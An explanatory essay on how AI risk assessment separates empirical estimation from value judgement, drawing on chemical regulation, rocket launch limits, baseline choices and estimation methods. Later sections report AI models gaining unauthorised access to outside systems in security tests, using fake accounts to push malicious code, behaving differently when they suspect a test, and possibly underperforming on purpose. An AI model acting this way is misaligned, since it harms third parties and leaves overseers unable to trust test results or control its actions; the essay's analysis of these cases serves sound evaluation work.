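# How AI Risk Assessment Separates Empirical Estimation from Value Judgement

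## Where the division between estimating and judging risk comes from

An AI risk assessment is a study of the harm an AI system could do. Developers, regulators and buyers use such studies to decide whether to release a system, change it or keep it out of use. Part of the work is using evidence to estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The rest is deciding how much of the harm people ought to accept, which depends on what people care about as well as on the evidence.

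Suppose two regional health boards, one northern and one southern, agree on the size of a risk but disagree about whether to accept it. They jointly test software that reads patients' messages to a clinic and moves the urgent ones to the top of the queue. Both conclude that each year about one patient in 50,000 will come to serious harm because the software left an urgent message waiting. Staffing, patients and waiting times are the same in both regions. The northern board approves the software because it would free hundreds of hours of nurses' time, which the board thinks justifies the harm. The southern board refuses because its members believe anyone who writes in with chest pain deserves a human reader, however many hours the software saves. A bigger trial might change the estimate, and a big enough change might alter a vote, but neither board could learn from a trial how to weigh nurses'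 time against a missed heart attack.

### What the words mean

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have set most of the vocabulary. Their *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, is advice for committees that write safety requirements into standards. ISO and IEC confirmed it as current in July 2025. The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the likelihood of harm and its severity.

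ISO/IEC break likelihood into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of an event that can cause harm, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the damage. For the clinic software, these are how many urgent messages arrive through this channel, how often the software misplaces one, and how often the patient gives up waiting and calls an ambulance. Severity is how bad the outcome is, from a night of untreated pain to a death. If the company adds a rule that sends every message containing "chest pain" straight to a nurse, the risk that remains is the residual risk.

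Everyday and expert usage are both looser. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) distinguished five technical meanings of "risk". The word can mean an unwanted event (lung cancer is a risk of smoking), the cause of one (smoking is a health risk), or the probability of one (a smoker's risk of a shortened life is up to 50%). The fourth meaning is the probability of an event multiplied by a measure of how bad it is, which Hansson called the standard meaning in professional risk analysis. The fifth covers decisions in which people know the probabilities, and he thought clear cases hardly exist outside textbook examples with dice and coins. Guide 51's "combination" is closest to the fourth meaning, though it does not require multiplication.

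A value judgement is a judgement about what matters or what ought to be accepted, which evidence alone cannot settle. Guide 51 includes one in its central term, tolerable risk, which it treats as the same thing as acceptable risk and defines as the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". It then defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so anyone who calls an AI system "safe" in this sense is both estimating its risk and endorsing a limit on how much risk is acceptable. ISO/IEC advise against using "safe" or "safety" as a label because readers take it as a promise of no risk. They prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", for example.

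Risk estimation means working out likelihood and severity from data, models or expert opinion. Risk evaluation means comparing that estimate with an acceptance criterion, which is any rule for deciding when a risk is acceptable. The two health boards agreed on the estimate but evaluated it differently.

### Chemicals, cancer and the Red Book

The best-known statement of the division comes from chemical regulation. It appears in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known in the field as the Red Book. Congress ordered the study from the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the US National Academies, because decisions about toxic substances had led to continual disputes.

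Older regulation had mostly dealt with poisoning. Toxicologists looked for a dose that had no effect on animals, then applied a safety factor to set the limit for people. In the 1970s Congress passed many new environmental and workplace laws, and the agencies turned to cancer. The old method failed there because nobody could show that any dose above zero had no effect. Officials had been able to set a limit based on a harmless dose and hardly notice they were making a choice, but now somebody had to decide how much cancer was acceptable.

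The evidence was also thin. According to the National Research Council, scientists had firmly linked fewer than 30 agents to cancer in humans, while some 1,500 reportedly caused it in animals. They had tested only about 7,000 of more than five million known chemicals. Regulators also faced pressure from several sides. Exposed groups wanted action without waiting for proof. Companies could estimate lost jobs and higher prices, while nobody could name the people a rule would save. Congress stepped in to keep the sweetener saccharin on the market. Under these conditions, critics feared that officials' wish to regulate a substance, or to leave it alone, would distort their reading of the science. Some wanted to take the scientific work away from the agencies.

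The idea of keeping the two apart was already in circulation. The US Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA, had earlier recommended analysing health data on pesticides independently of the economic impact. The Red Book committee turned the idea into a general scheme. In its first chapter, the National Academies' *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the committee divided risk assessment into four steps:

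1. Hazard identification: can the substance cause the disease at all? Human data rarely settle this, so assessors usually rely on animal tests.
2. Dose-response assessment: how much more disease does a given dose bring? Testers typically give one group of animals the highest dose they can tolerate and another group half of that, and assessors then extrapolate down to the far smaller doses that people meet. The largest study on record used 24,000 animals and could still only aim at the dose that raises tumour incidence by 1%, when agencies often worry about risks between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000.
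3. Exposure assessment: who comes into contact with the substance, how much of it, how often and for how long?
4. Risk characterisation: given those doses and those exposures, how many people will fall ill, and how uncertain is the figure?

The National Academies committee called everything after that risk management. At this stage, an agency compares possible actions and chooses one, taking into account political, social, economic and engineering considerations. The committee wrote that this choice "necessarily requires the use of value judgments" about whether the risk is acceptable and whether the cost of controlling it is reasonable.

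The committee's lead recommendation was a "clear conceptual distinction" between assessment and management, but according to the National Academies summary, it rejected the stronger proposal of a separate organisation for the science. It reasoned that the basic problem was missing data, which no reorganisation would supply, and that a detached body would respond more slowly to the agencies' needs. It wanted assessors and managers to keep talking, and it wanted written assessments, open to outside review, that gave the reasons for each assumption. It also thought that the scientific side involved policy, since assessors have to choose between plausible assumptions where data are missing.

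William Ruckelshaus, then head of the EPA, took a stricter view the same year. He said risk assessment "must be based on scientific evidence and scientific consensus only", because any suspicion of political influence would destroy public confidence (quoted in *The Peril of Risk Assessment*, *Regulation*, 1991). The warning about trust is reasonable, but as a description of the work, the remark does not fit the committee's own account of how assessors fill gaps. A decade later, in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993), former committee member D. Warner North thought one could argue that agencies had separated assessment from management too much. He also complained that they had used simple procedures, suitable for a first screening, in major regulatory decisions.

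### The 1996 revision

In 1996 another National Research Council committee went further in a report called *Understanding Risk*. The Red Book had treated the fourth step, characterisation, as a final summary that adds no new science. In the opening chapter, *The Idea of Risk Characterization*, the committee called that view "seriously deficient", arguing that an accurate summary can still answer a question nobody needed answered.

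The committee used dioxin, a toxic pollutant, as one of its examples. The EPA spent $6 million on a reassessment, finished in 1994, which condensed an estimated $1 billion of research into a 2,000-page document and then a 96-page characterisation, but the scientific dispute remained unresolved. The committee was more concerned that even a settled answer would have been of limited use. Officials who license a waste incinerator must consider many chemicals and many outcomes besides cancer, and the neighbours may mainly want to know whether it is fair to put another toxic site in a place that already has several.

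The planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada went wrong in a similar way. The government spent billions of dollars studying how the site might leak, but many opponents were asking why it wanted to bury the waste permanently now, when regulators considered surface storage acceptably safe well into the next century, and why in a state with no nuclear power plants. The National Academies' chapter *Judgment in the Risk Decision Process* adds the example of 1970s comparisons of coal and nuclear power, which left out the option of letting demand for electricity grow more slowly.

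The National Academies committee's remedy was to let the decision shape the analysis from the start, and to characterise risk through two linked activities, analysis and deliberation. It defined analysis as the use of rigorous, repeatable methods to answer factual questions, and deliberation as the discussion, reflection and persuasion through which people raise issues and reach decisions. The people who bear the risk take part in both, along with experts and officials.

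A Florida power company worked roughly this way when looking for a site for a new plant in 1989. Consultants scored possible sites against weighted criteria. Company staff and an outside environmental advisory group discussed the results and told the consultants which criteria and weights to use next. After several rounds, six sites remained, and these were ranked in a fifth round. In talks over by-products of disinfecting drinking water, by contrast, discussion led to a call for more analysis. The negotiators discovered that they knew too little about untreated water in different regions to set a lasting limit, so they proposed a provisional one and a rule requiring large water suppliers to collect the missing data.

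The committee still separated facts from values. It insisted that no amount of analysis can determine whether a 30% lifetime cancer risk to one person is better or worse than a 15% risk to each of two people, even though the expected number of cancers is 0.3 in both cases. Specialists supply the knowledge, and the participants make the value-laden choices. The committee also still wanted to protect the analysis from political pressure on its findings, as it wrote in its closing chapter, the National Academies' *Principles for Risk Characterization*. In the 1983 scheme, value judgements came mainly at the end, when somebody decides what to do about an estimate, but in the 1996 scheme they also come at the beginning, when somebody decides what is worth estimating. This is more expensive, and the committee accepted that a standard procedure is enough for many routine decisions. It claimed only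 that its approach "holds much promise", which is about as much as its examples support.

### The stages used for AI

People who assess AI systems mostly use stages taken from general standards. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) set out five: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Their order comes from ISO 31000, *Risk management* (ISO, 2018), a general standard for organisations of any kind. The standard is still in force, though ISO's catalogue now marks it for revision.

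ISO 31000 defines risk broadly as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes unexpected gains as well as missed sales targets. Ziosi and colleagues therefore take their content mainly from Guide 51, where risk means harm. The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US standards agency NIST, groups similar work under the headings Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Map covers much of planning and identification, Measure corresponds to analysis, and Manage includes the response. The framework leaves others to decide how much risk is tolerable.

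The Red Book's steps fit this sequence fairly well. Hazard identification belongs to identification, dose-response and exposure assessment belong to analysis, and characterisation presents the results to decision-makers. Evaluation and mitigation are what the 1983 committee called management. But the term "risk assessment" can cause confusion, because ISO uses it for identification, analysis and evaluation together. It therefore includes the comparison with a criterion that the Red Book excluded. An engineer trained on ISO 31000 can report that an assessment found a risk acceptable, while a toxicologist trained on the Red Book would say that an assessment cannot determine this.

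Organisations make the largest choices in the planning stage, which has no counterpart among the Red Book's four steps. ISO tells them to set their risk criteria before they identify or analyse any risks, and to make the criteria reflect their "values, objectives and resources". The acceptance criterion might be a numerical limit, or a duty to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Setting criteria also means deciding how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, over what period, and how to treat several risks at once. These decisions affect what evidence is collected. If the southern health board had decided in planning that only deaths count, its testers would have had no reason to record the patient who spent a night in pain.

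Setting the limit before seeing the result makes it harder for a board to pick one that the product happens to meet. The protection is only partial, because ISO calls criteria "dynamic" and asks organisations to keep reviewing them, and ISO/IEC ask for the tolerable level to be reviewed when technology or knowledge improves. These reviews are sensible, but they also give an organisation an acceptable reason to change the limit later. The difficulty is greater for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Ziosi and colleagues point out that such systems keep changing and that objectives are hard to separate from the findings of risk identification and analysis, so it is unclear when a developer knows enough to settle the objectives.

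Once the criteria exist, the remaining stages form a loop. Assessors estimate the risk and compare it with the criterion. If the risk is too high, the developer adds safety measures, and the assessors estimate the residual risk and compare again. Every stage involves both measurement and choice, but the proportions differ greatly between stages.

| Stage | What assessors measure or find out | What someone has to choose |
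|---|---|---|
| Planning | Who will use the system, where and for what | Which harms are in scope, how to measure them, and the acceptance criterion |
| Identification | How the system could fail, how people could misuse it, and who could suffer | How widely to search and whose concerns to include |
| Analysis | Likelihood and severity, with their uncertainty | Methods, and assumptions where data run out |
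| Evaluation | The gap between the estimate and the criterion | Whether to accept the risk, reduce it or study it further |
| Mitigation | How much each measure lowers the risk, and the residual risk | Which measures are worth their cost and when to stop |

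## Choosing which harms count and what to compare them with

During planning, assessors decide what counts as harm, to whom, over what period and where, how closely the system must be involved, and what to compare the harm with. Each choice can change the estimate, sometimes enough to turn a refusal into an approval, even though the system stays the same. Rocket launches illustrate this well because the US government publishes its limits as numbers and changed them in 2016.

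### One limit or three

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches in the United States, limits the expected number of public casualties per launch, meaning the average if the same launch were repeated many times. It counts three hazards: falling debris, toxic gas, and the blast wave from a distant explosion. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) set a separate limit of 0.00003 expected casualties for each hazard. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced these with a single limit of 0.0001 for all three combined.

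A rocket with a debris risk of 45 in a million, and 5 in a million each for gas and blast, would have failed the old rule because of the debris. It passes the new one because its total is only 55 in a million. The old limits added up to 90 in a million and the new limit is 100, so on these three hazards any launch that met the old limits also meets the new one. The FAA also now states the limit to one significant figure, because it considers the calculations too uncertain for more, so a total of 149 in a million rounds down to 1 in 10,000 and passes. Launches with totals between 90 and 149 in a million used to need a waiver. The FAA estimated that dropping those waivers would save it and the industry between $8.3 million and $16.7 million.

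The FAA had copied its old limit from the US Air Force. In 2010, after more than 5,000 launches, the Air Force decided it could accept a risk of 100 in a million for the combined hazards without harming public safety, and NASA adopted the same figure. But the launch record is weak support for the change. Even if all 5,000 launches had run exactly at the new limit, the expected total would be half a casualty, so a record without casualties is unsurprising under either limit. The FAA reasoned the same way when a company asked it to loosen a separate limit of one in a million for any individual. It kept that limit, replying that a few thousand launches without a casualty were what one would expect at that level of risk.

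Which risks a limit covers matters as much as the number. The FAA also set separate limits for launch and re-entry. A capsule with a risk of 80 in a million at launch and 80 in a million at re-entry would exceed a single limit of 1 in 10,000, but it meets two separate limits of that size. If the capsule fails in orbit and later falls at random, that risk counts towards neither limit, because the law lets the FAA license only deliberate re-entries. ACTA, a company that commented on the draft, complained that this risk "appears to be neglected", and the FAA agreed that it does not regulate such re-entries.

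The combined limit was still in force in August 2026, according to *Safety criteria* in the eCFR, the government's online text of current rules. The FAA now counts people on ships, whom the 2010 limits excluded. It still leaves people in aircraft out of the total and protects them through a separate rule. Staff at neighbouring launch operations have a separate limit, twice the public's. Reclassifying a hundred technicians as neighbouring staff could therefore make an illegal launch legal without moving any of them.

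All these limits apply per launch. At 1 in 10,000, a programme with ten launches a year would cause 0.001 expected casualties a year, and one with 200 launches would cause 0.02, or one casualty every 50 years on average. Each launch is equally legal in both programmes, but a yearly limit could allow the first programme and prohibit the second.

### The same choices for AI

Frontier developers focus their main safety policies on a narrow set of harms. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) found that these policies concentrate on harms that are severe and widespread, have a credible cause, and could be sudden or irreversible. The survey was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In practice, the policies focus on weapons of mass destruction, major cyberattacks and AI systems acting against human intentions. If a chatbot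 slowly deepened the depression of 100,000 users, an assessment under such a policy could leave this out entirely, though the developer might address it under another policy.

Assessors also choose whose harms to count. Ziosi and colleagues cite a standard from the engineering body IEEE that lists the people affected by self-driving cars, from passengers and pedestrians to taxi unions and parking enforcers. A car that halves the number of crashes is an improvement for everybody if assessors count only injuries on the road, but it also does harm if they count lost livelihoods. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, describes an older case, in which European meat inspectors define risk as risk to public health and measure it by the presence of bacteria such as *Salmonella*. This definition excludes the suffering of the animals.

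The figure also depends on the period it covers. A yearly risk of one patient in 50,000, as with the clinic software, is about one in 5,000 over ten years. A longer period can bring in different harms too, such as nurses slowly losing the skill of sorting messages themselves, which nobody would see in a six-month trial.

The territory an assessment covers can matter even more for software, which crosses borders easily. Suppose criminals use a voice-cloning system to defraud 40 people in the developer's country and 360 abroad. A regulator in that country who counts only residents will record a tenth of the victims.

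Assessors must also decide how direct the causal link has to be. Under a "but for" test, a harm counts only if it would not have happened without the system. Meta's 2025 framework used such a test, under which a model reached the "critical" level only if a threat scenario would not occur without "this particular model". *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) shows the weakness of this reasoning with the example of a worker exposed to asbestos in five mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold every owner liable. Similarly, if five AI models had each helped the same attacker, a strict "but for" test could count the harm against none of them, while a test that counts any substantial contribution would count it against all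 five.

### Compared with what?

Marginal risk is the risk a system adds compared with a stated baseline. It is often a sensible measure because some harms predate AI. Criminals attacked computer networks before chatbots existed, for example, so a developer can't reasonably be held responsible for all such attacks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore recommends that limits usually apply to the increase in risk where AI worsens an existing danger. Where AI creates the danger, there is less baseline risk to subtract. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk in each scenario without language models, mainly from historical frequencies. It makes an exception for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because these have no such baseline.

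Assessors use several baselines. One is a world without AI, or at least without modern AI. For example, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Assessors can also compare a model with human performance, the developer's previous model, or a competitor's model.

Human performance is the natural baseline when software takes over an existing job. If one patient in 40,000 was seriously harmed each year when nurses sorted the clinic's messages by hand, software with a rate of one in 50,000 would lower the risk. But this comparison requires knowing how well the nurses did. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, point out that the correct answers needed to score both processes are often missing, especially for old systems that people consider safe by convention. They propose a way to compare the two processes without those answers.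 Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that human baselines in AI testing must be more rigorous and transparent before such comparisons are very informative.

The choice between the other baselines matters most when models follow one another quickly. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack that shuts down a country's hospital network is 1.0% without AI, rises to 1.2% when a developer releases a model, and rises to 1.4% when it releases its next one. Suppose also that the developer accepts any increase of up to 0.3 percentage points.

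| Baseline for the second model | Risk at the baseline | Increase | Within the developer's limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0% | 0.4 points | No |
| The developer's previous model | 1.2% | 0.2 points | Yes |
| A competitor's model that had already raised the risk to 1.4% | 1.4% | None | Yes |

The last row assumes a slightly different history, in which a rival released a comparable model first. The other two rows describe the same facts, with a total increase twice that from the latest release. If the developer releases eight more models, each with the same effect, the risk will reach 3.0%, even though every release will have passed when compared with its predecessor.

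Reporting relative increases makes this worse. The first step, from 1.0% to 1.2%, is a 20% increase, while the tenth, from 2.8% to 3.0%, is only about 7%. A developer who reported relative increases would appear to be making steadily safer releases while adding 0.2 percentage points of risk each time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also recommends absolute increases, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

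### The boiling frog

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) object to "post-AI" baselines, which include existing AI models, mainly because each model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. Other researchers call this the "boiling frog" problem, after the frog that supposedly fails to notice slowly heating water. Alaga and Chen also found that developers were inconsistent in stating which baseline they used. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), comparing a new model with others on the market has some value, but using existing models as the baseline could let risk grow exponentially.

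Competitors' models are the least reassuring baseline. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to this baseline in some form. OpenAI, for instance, allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival released a similarly capable model with weaker ones, provided that it announced the change, stayed more protective than the rival, and did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The reasoning is that an attacker who can already use the rival's model gains little from a second one.

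That holds only if the attacker knows about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing extra from using both. It also applies only to deliberate misuse. If one chatbot gives dangerous health advice, a second that does the same exposes more patients to it. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping control, adding a second such model roughly doubles the chance that at least one escapes. A developer also has to judge a rival's model from outside, which is difficult because even a model's own developer can find it hard to assess. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed one of the company's own thresholds.

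Fixed baselines also face serious objections. The Frontier Model Forum argues that they could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones carry on, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. The forum represents companies that would benefit from flexibility, but its second point is right. Suppose hospitals caused 0.1 percentage points of the rise from 1.0% to 1.4% by neglecting security updates. A comparison with the past would attribute all 0.4 points to AI developers, although they caused only 0.3. To correct this, assessors would need to know what today's risk would be without AI, which nobody can observe.

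Absolute risk is also hard to estimate, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. If the true starting risk could be anywhere from 0.3% to 3%, a rise of 0.2 points is much smaller than the uncertainty. A test that gives one group of people an AI model and another group only a search engine can detect a difference between them even if nobody knows the starting risk. But if the model makes an attacker 20% more likely to succeed, assessors still need some idea of how often attackers try and succeed to estimate how many more successful attacks to expect.

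An assessment can report both the risk a developer adds and the total risk. Alaga and Chen ask for something close to this. They want developers to state their baseline and to prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Choosing the baseline means deciding what a developer may take as given, including risks created by its competitors or its own earlier models. Once the baseline is set, the size of the increase is an empirical question. Regulators in other fields have sometimes chosen the baseline themselves. For example, a European transport principle requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones.

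The comparison can also go out of date, which matters most for open-weight models because anyone can download and modify them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that such a model adds little risk if it only offers what is already cheap and available elsewhere, but notes that most evaluations still do not check systematically whether this is the case. Users can later retrain the model in ways that weaken its protections, so even a good comparison on release day does not establish how much harm will follow.

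### Harms that are hard to count

Risk assessments leave out some harms because nobody knows how to quantify them. For example, a person may lose autonomy when software steers their choices, or people may stop trusting what they read. Ziosi and colleagues note that tests of what a model can do are poorly suited to risks such as violations of fundamental rights, which do not show up in the model's performance alone. Fry goes further, arguing that the probability and impact of some AI harms are incalculable, and that the idea of risk already includes a judgement about whose interests matter most.

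The harm is left out partly because it is hard to measure. If the clinic's patients became less frank because software was reading their messages, the health boards would struggle to estimate the size of the change or how much it harmed the patients. But leaving the harm out of the total has the same effect as valuing it at zero, a value that no measurement supports.

Difficulty of measurement also doesn't fully explain which harms developers leave out. The Frontier Model Forum describes dangerous autonomous behaviour by AI as entirely novel and without established methods of assessment, yet lists it among the areas that developers increasingly agree to include. They include it because the possible harm is enormous. So when a developer says that eroded trust is too vague to assess, it is fair to ask why vagueness rules out one harm and not the other. The developer may have a good answer,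 such as that lost trust can recover, unlike the victims of a pandemic, but that answer is a value judgement that other people can dispute.

Measuring a harm with a number still requires judgement. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of hiring software, which measure unfairness in many ways. A common test treats the outcome as unfair if any group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. If the software selects 50 of 100 men, it passes when it selects 41 of 100 women (a ratio of 0.82) but fails when it selects 39 (0.78). The 80% line comes from legal precedent and tradition, and Wilson and colleagues found no evidence that it marks unfairness better than 70% or 90% would. Only one of the 21 common measures they examined could express how probable the harm was, and 75% of the time researchers reported results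 without estimating how much they might vary.

A rough measure can still be useful. The health boards could count how many messages mention alcohol or sexual health before and after the software arrives, and ask a sample of patients what they now leave out. This would capture only some of what patients mean by trust, so the boards would need to describe the rest in words alongside the figure of one in 50,000. But a vague harm is easy to exaggerate, and a board member who dislikes the software could use it to block almost anything.

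## Estimating how likely a harm is

The health boards agreed that the clinic software would seriously harm about one patient in 50,000 each year. Assessors can estimate such a figure by counting past harms, testing the system, modelling the steps that lead to harm, or asking experts. With AI they usually have to combine these methods, because few harms are on record and tests cover only part of what happens in use.

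### Counting past events

The simplest estimate is the number of harms divided by the number of opportunities for harm. This method needs many events, complete records and a future that resembles the past. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, can count its crashes per million miles, but most AI developers have no comparable data. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes reports of AI incidents as too scarce for solid statistics, and an incident with last year's model may reveal little about this year's. Misuse is especially hard to count, because criminals don't disclose failed attacks and many victims keep quiet to protect their reputations.

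The rate also depends on what counts as an opportunity for harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought the model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in transcripts it had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The second rate is much lower largely because the wider search included many transcripts from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. All four incidents also came from tests built by a single outside company, in which a configuration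 error had connected the model to the open internet, so neither rate is a good guide to what Claude does for customers.

A record with no harms sets only an upper limit on the risk. As a rule of thumb, after *n* trials without an event, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). If 30,000 patients used the clinic software for a year and none came to serious harm, the yearly risk could still be one in 10,000, five times the boards' estimate. Showing that the risk is below one in 50,000 would take 150,000 patients using the software for a year without serious harm.

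### Testing the system

Tests let assessors create opportunities for harm to occur instead of waiting for them. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

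Nine in 43 is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. More runs would narrow that range but would not make the figure more relevant to ordinary use. The figure is for that task with internet access, which AISI had deliberately allowed, and without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) gives four criteria for an informative test. The test should resemble real conditions, detect meaningful changes in performance, be relevant to the particular risk, and follow sound measurement practice. One example is HonestCyberEval, a test that takes few resources to run and shows the model which pieces of code contain a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real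 attack, but one that passes may still be unable to find flaws alone.

Testers can also miss some of the behaviour they are looking for. AISI uses an automated monitor to detect cheating in its tests, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may overlook some cases.

### When the model suspects a test

A rate measured in tests applies in real use only if the system behaves the same way in both. This is increasingly doubtful because recent models often recognise tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

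A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 found that in 43% of audit transcripts, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objected that the company barely estimated how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

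A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change how often it cheats. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but a fivefold change from a single sentence is large enough to matter when estimating how likely a harm is.

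Suppose a model cheats in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, testers will measure a cheating rate of about 1.4%. If it suspects one in only 5% of ordinary work, the rate there will be about 9.6%, seven times as high. Testers could correct for this if they knew both underlying rates, but a test of 43 runs would contain only about two in which the model suspects nothing.

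A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse in tests than it would be in use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated too. It might have spared people it believed to be real, but it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of tests explains the improvement.

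Tests of ability can also understate what a model can do, either because testers fail to bring out its full ability or because the model deliberately underperforms. Every estimate based on those tests will then be too low. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* expects that this possibility would outweigh every other source of uncertainty in its calculations if assessors included it explicitly.

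### Breaking a harm into steps

When a harm is too rare to estimate its likelihood from past cases and too dangerous to test, assessors can model how it would happen. Engineers do this with fault trees, which start from an accident and work back to its causes, and event trees, which start from a failure and work forward to its consequences. Both methods replace a probability that assessors can't estimate directly with several that they may be able to estimate.

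For the clinic software, serious harm requires four things to happen in turn. The software misplaces an urgent message (A), no nurse notices in time (B), the patient does not seek help elsewhere (C), and the delay does serious damage (D). The probability of the whole chain is

P(harm) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) × P(D | A, B, C)

where the bar means "given that". Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. This matters because a nurse may be less likely to notice a misplaced message than an average one. To keep the sum simple, suppose that every patient sends one urgent message a year.

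| Step | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software misplaces the message | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| No nurse notices in time | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Patient does not seek help elsewhere | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Delay causes serious harm | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| Whole chain | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 3,125 |

The high value for each step is four times the low one, so the high value for the whole four-step chain is 256 times the low one. That range overstates the uncertainty if the errors are unrelated, because four separate guesses are unlikely to all be too low. If each step's range also has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and being wrong by a given factor is equally likely in either direction, the 90% range for the chain runs from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 12,500, a factor of 16.

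Errors often have a common cause, though. If the testers misjudged how overworked the clinics are, they may have been too optimistic both about nurses noticing messages and about how much damage a delay does. The range then widens again towards the extremes in the table. The model also includes only the routes to harm that its builders thought of. If the software sometimes marks an urgent message as answered and the model omits this, the estimate will leave out the resulting harm, however carefully the other four numbers were chosen.

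### A full method, applied to cybercrime

Two papers from December 2025, led by the research group SaferAI, combine all these sources. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies them to criminals and states that use AI for hacking.

The researchers first combined types of attacker, target and attack into hundreds of possible scenarios, then worked with four security experts to narrow them to nine. They favoured attacks with a historical record and dropped any that seemed unrealistic or in which they expected AI to make little difference. The nine scenarios range from an amateur sending fake invoices to a state stealing weapons designs.

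Next they estimated the baseline risk without AI. In their worked example, gangs of about ten people break into small and medium-sized companies, steal data, lock the files and demand a ransom. They calculated the yearly damage by multiplying the number of gangs, the number of attempts each makes a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the cost of a successful attack.

No register of such gangs exists, so the researchers estimated their number from a chain of rough figures. They assumed that 700 groups rent ransomware from larger criminal organisations and that about 200 of these are gangs of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of those gangs attack companies of this kind, that 40% of those attackers both steal and lock data, and that 29% of that last group get in through flaws in public-facing software. That leaves about ten gangs, with a plausible range from one to 40. The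 researchers estimated that each gang makes 200 attempts per year, with a range from 75 to 500.

The gang must succeed at all nine steps of an attack. Each step has at least a 50% chance of success, but the whole attack succeeds only 6.4% of the time. A successful attack costs about $0.8 million on average, so the baseline is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

One security expert reviewed each baseline model. To check that reviewers were paying attention, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and does not show that he would notice a subtler error.

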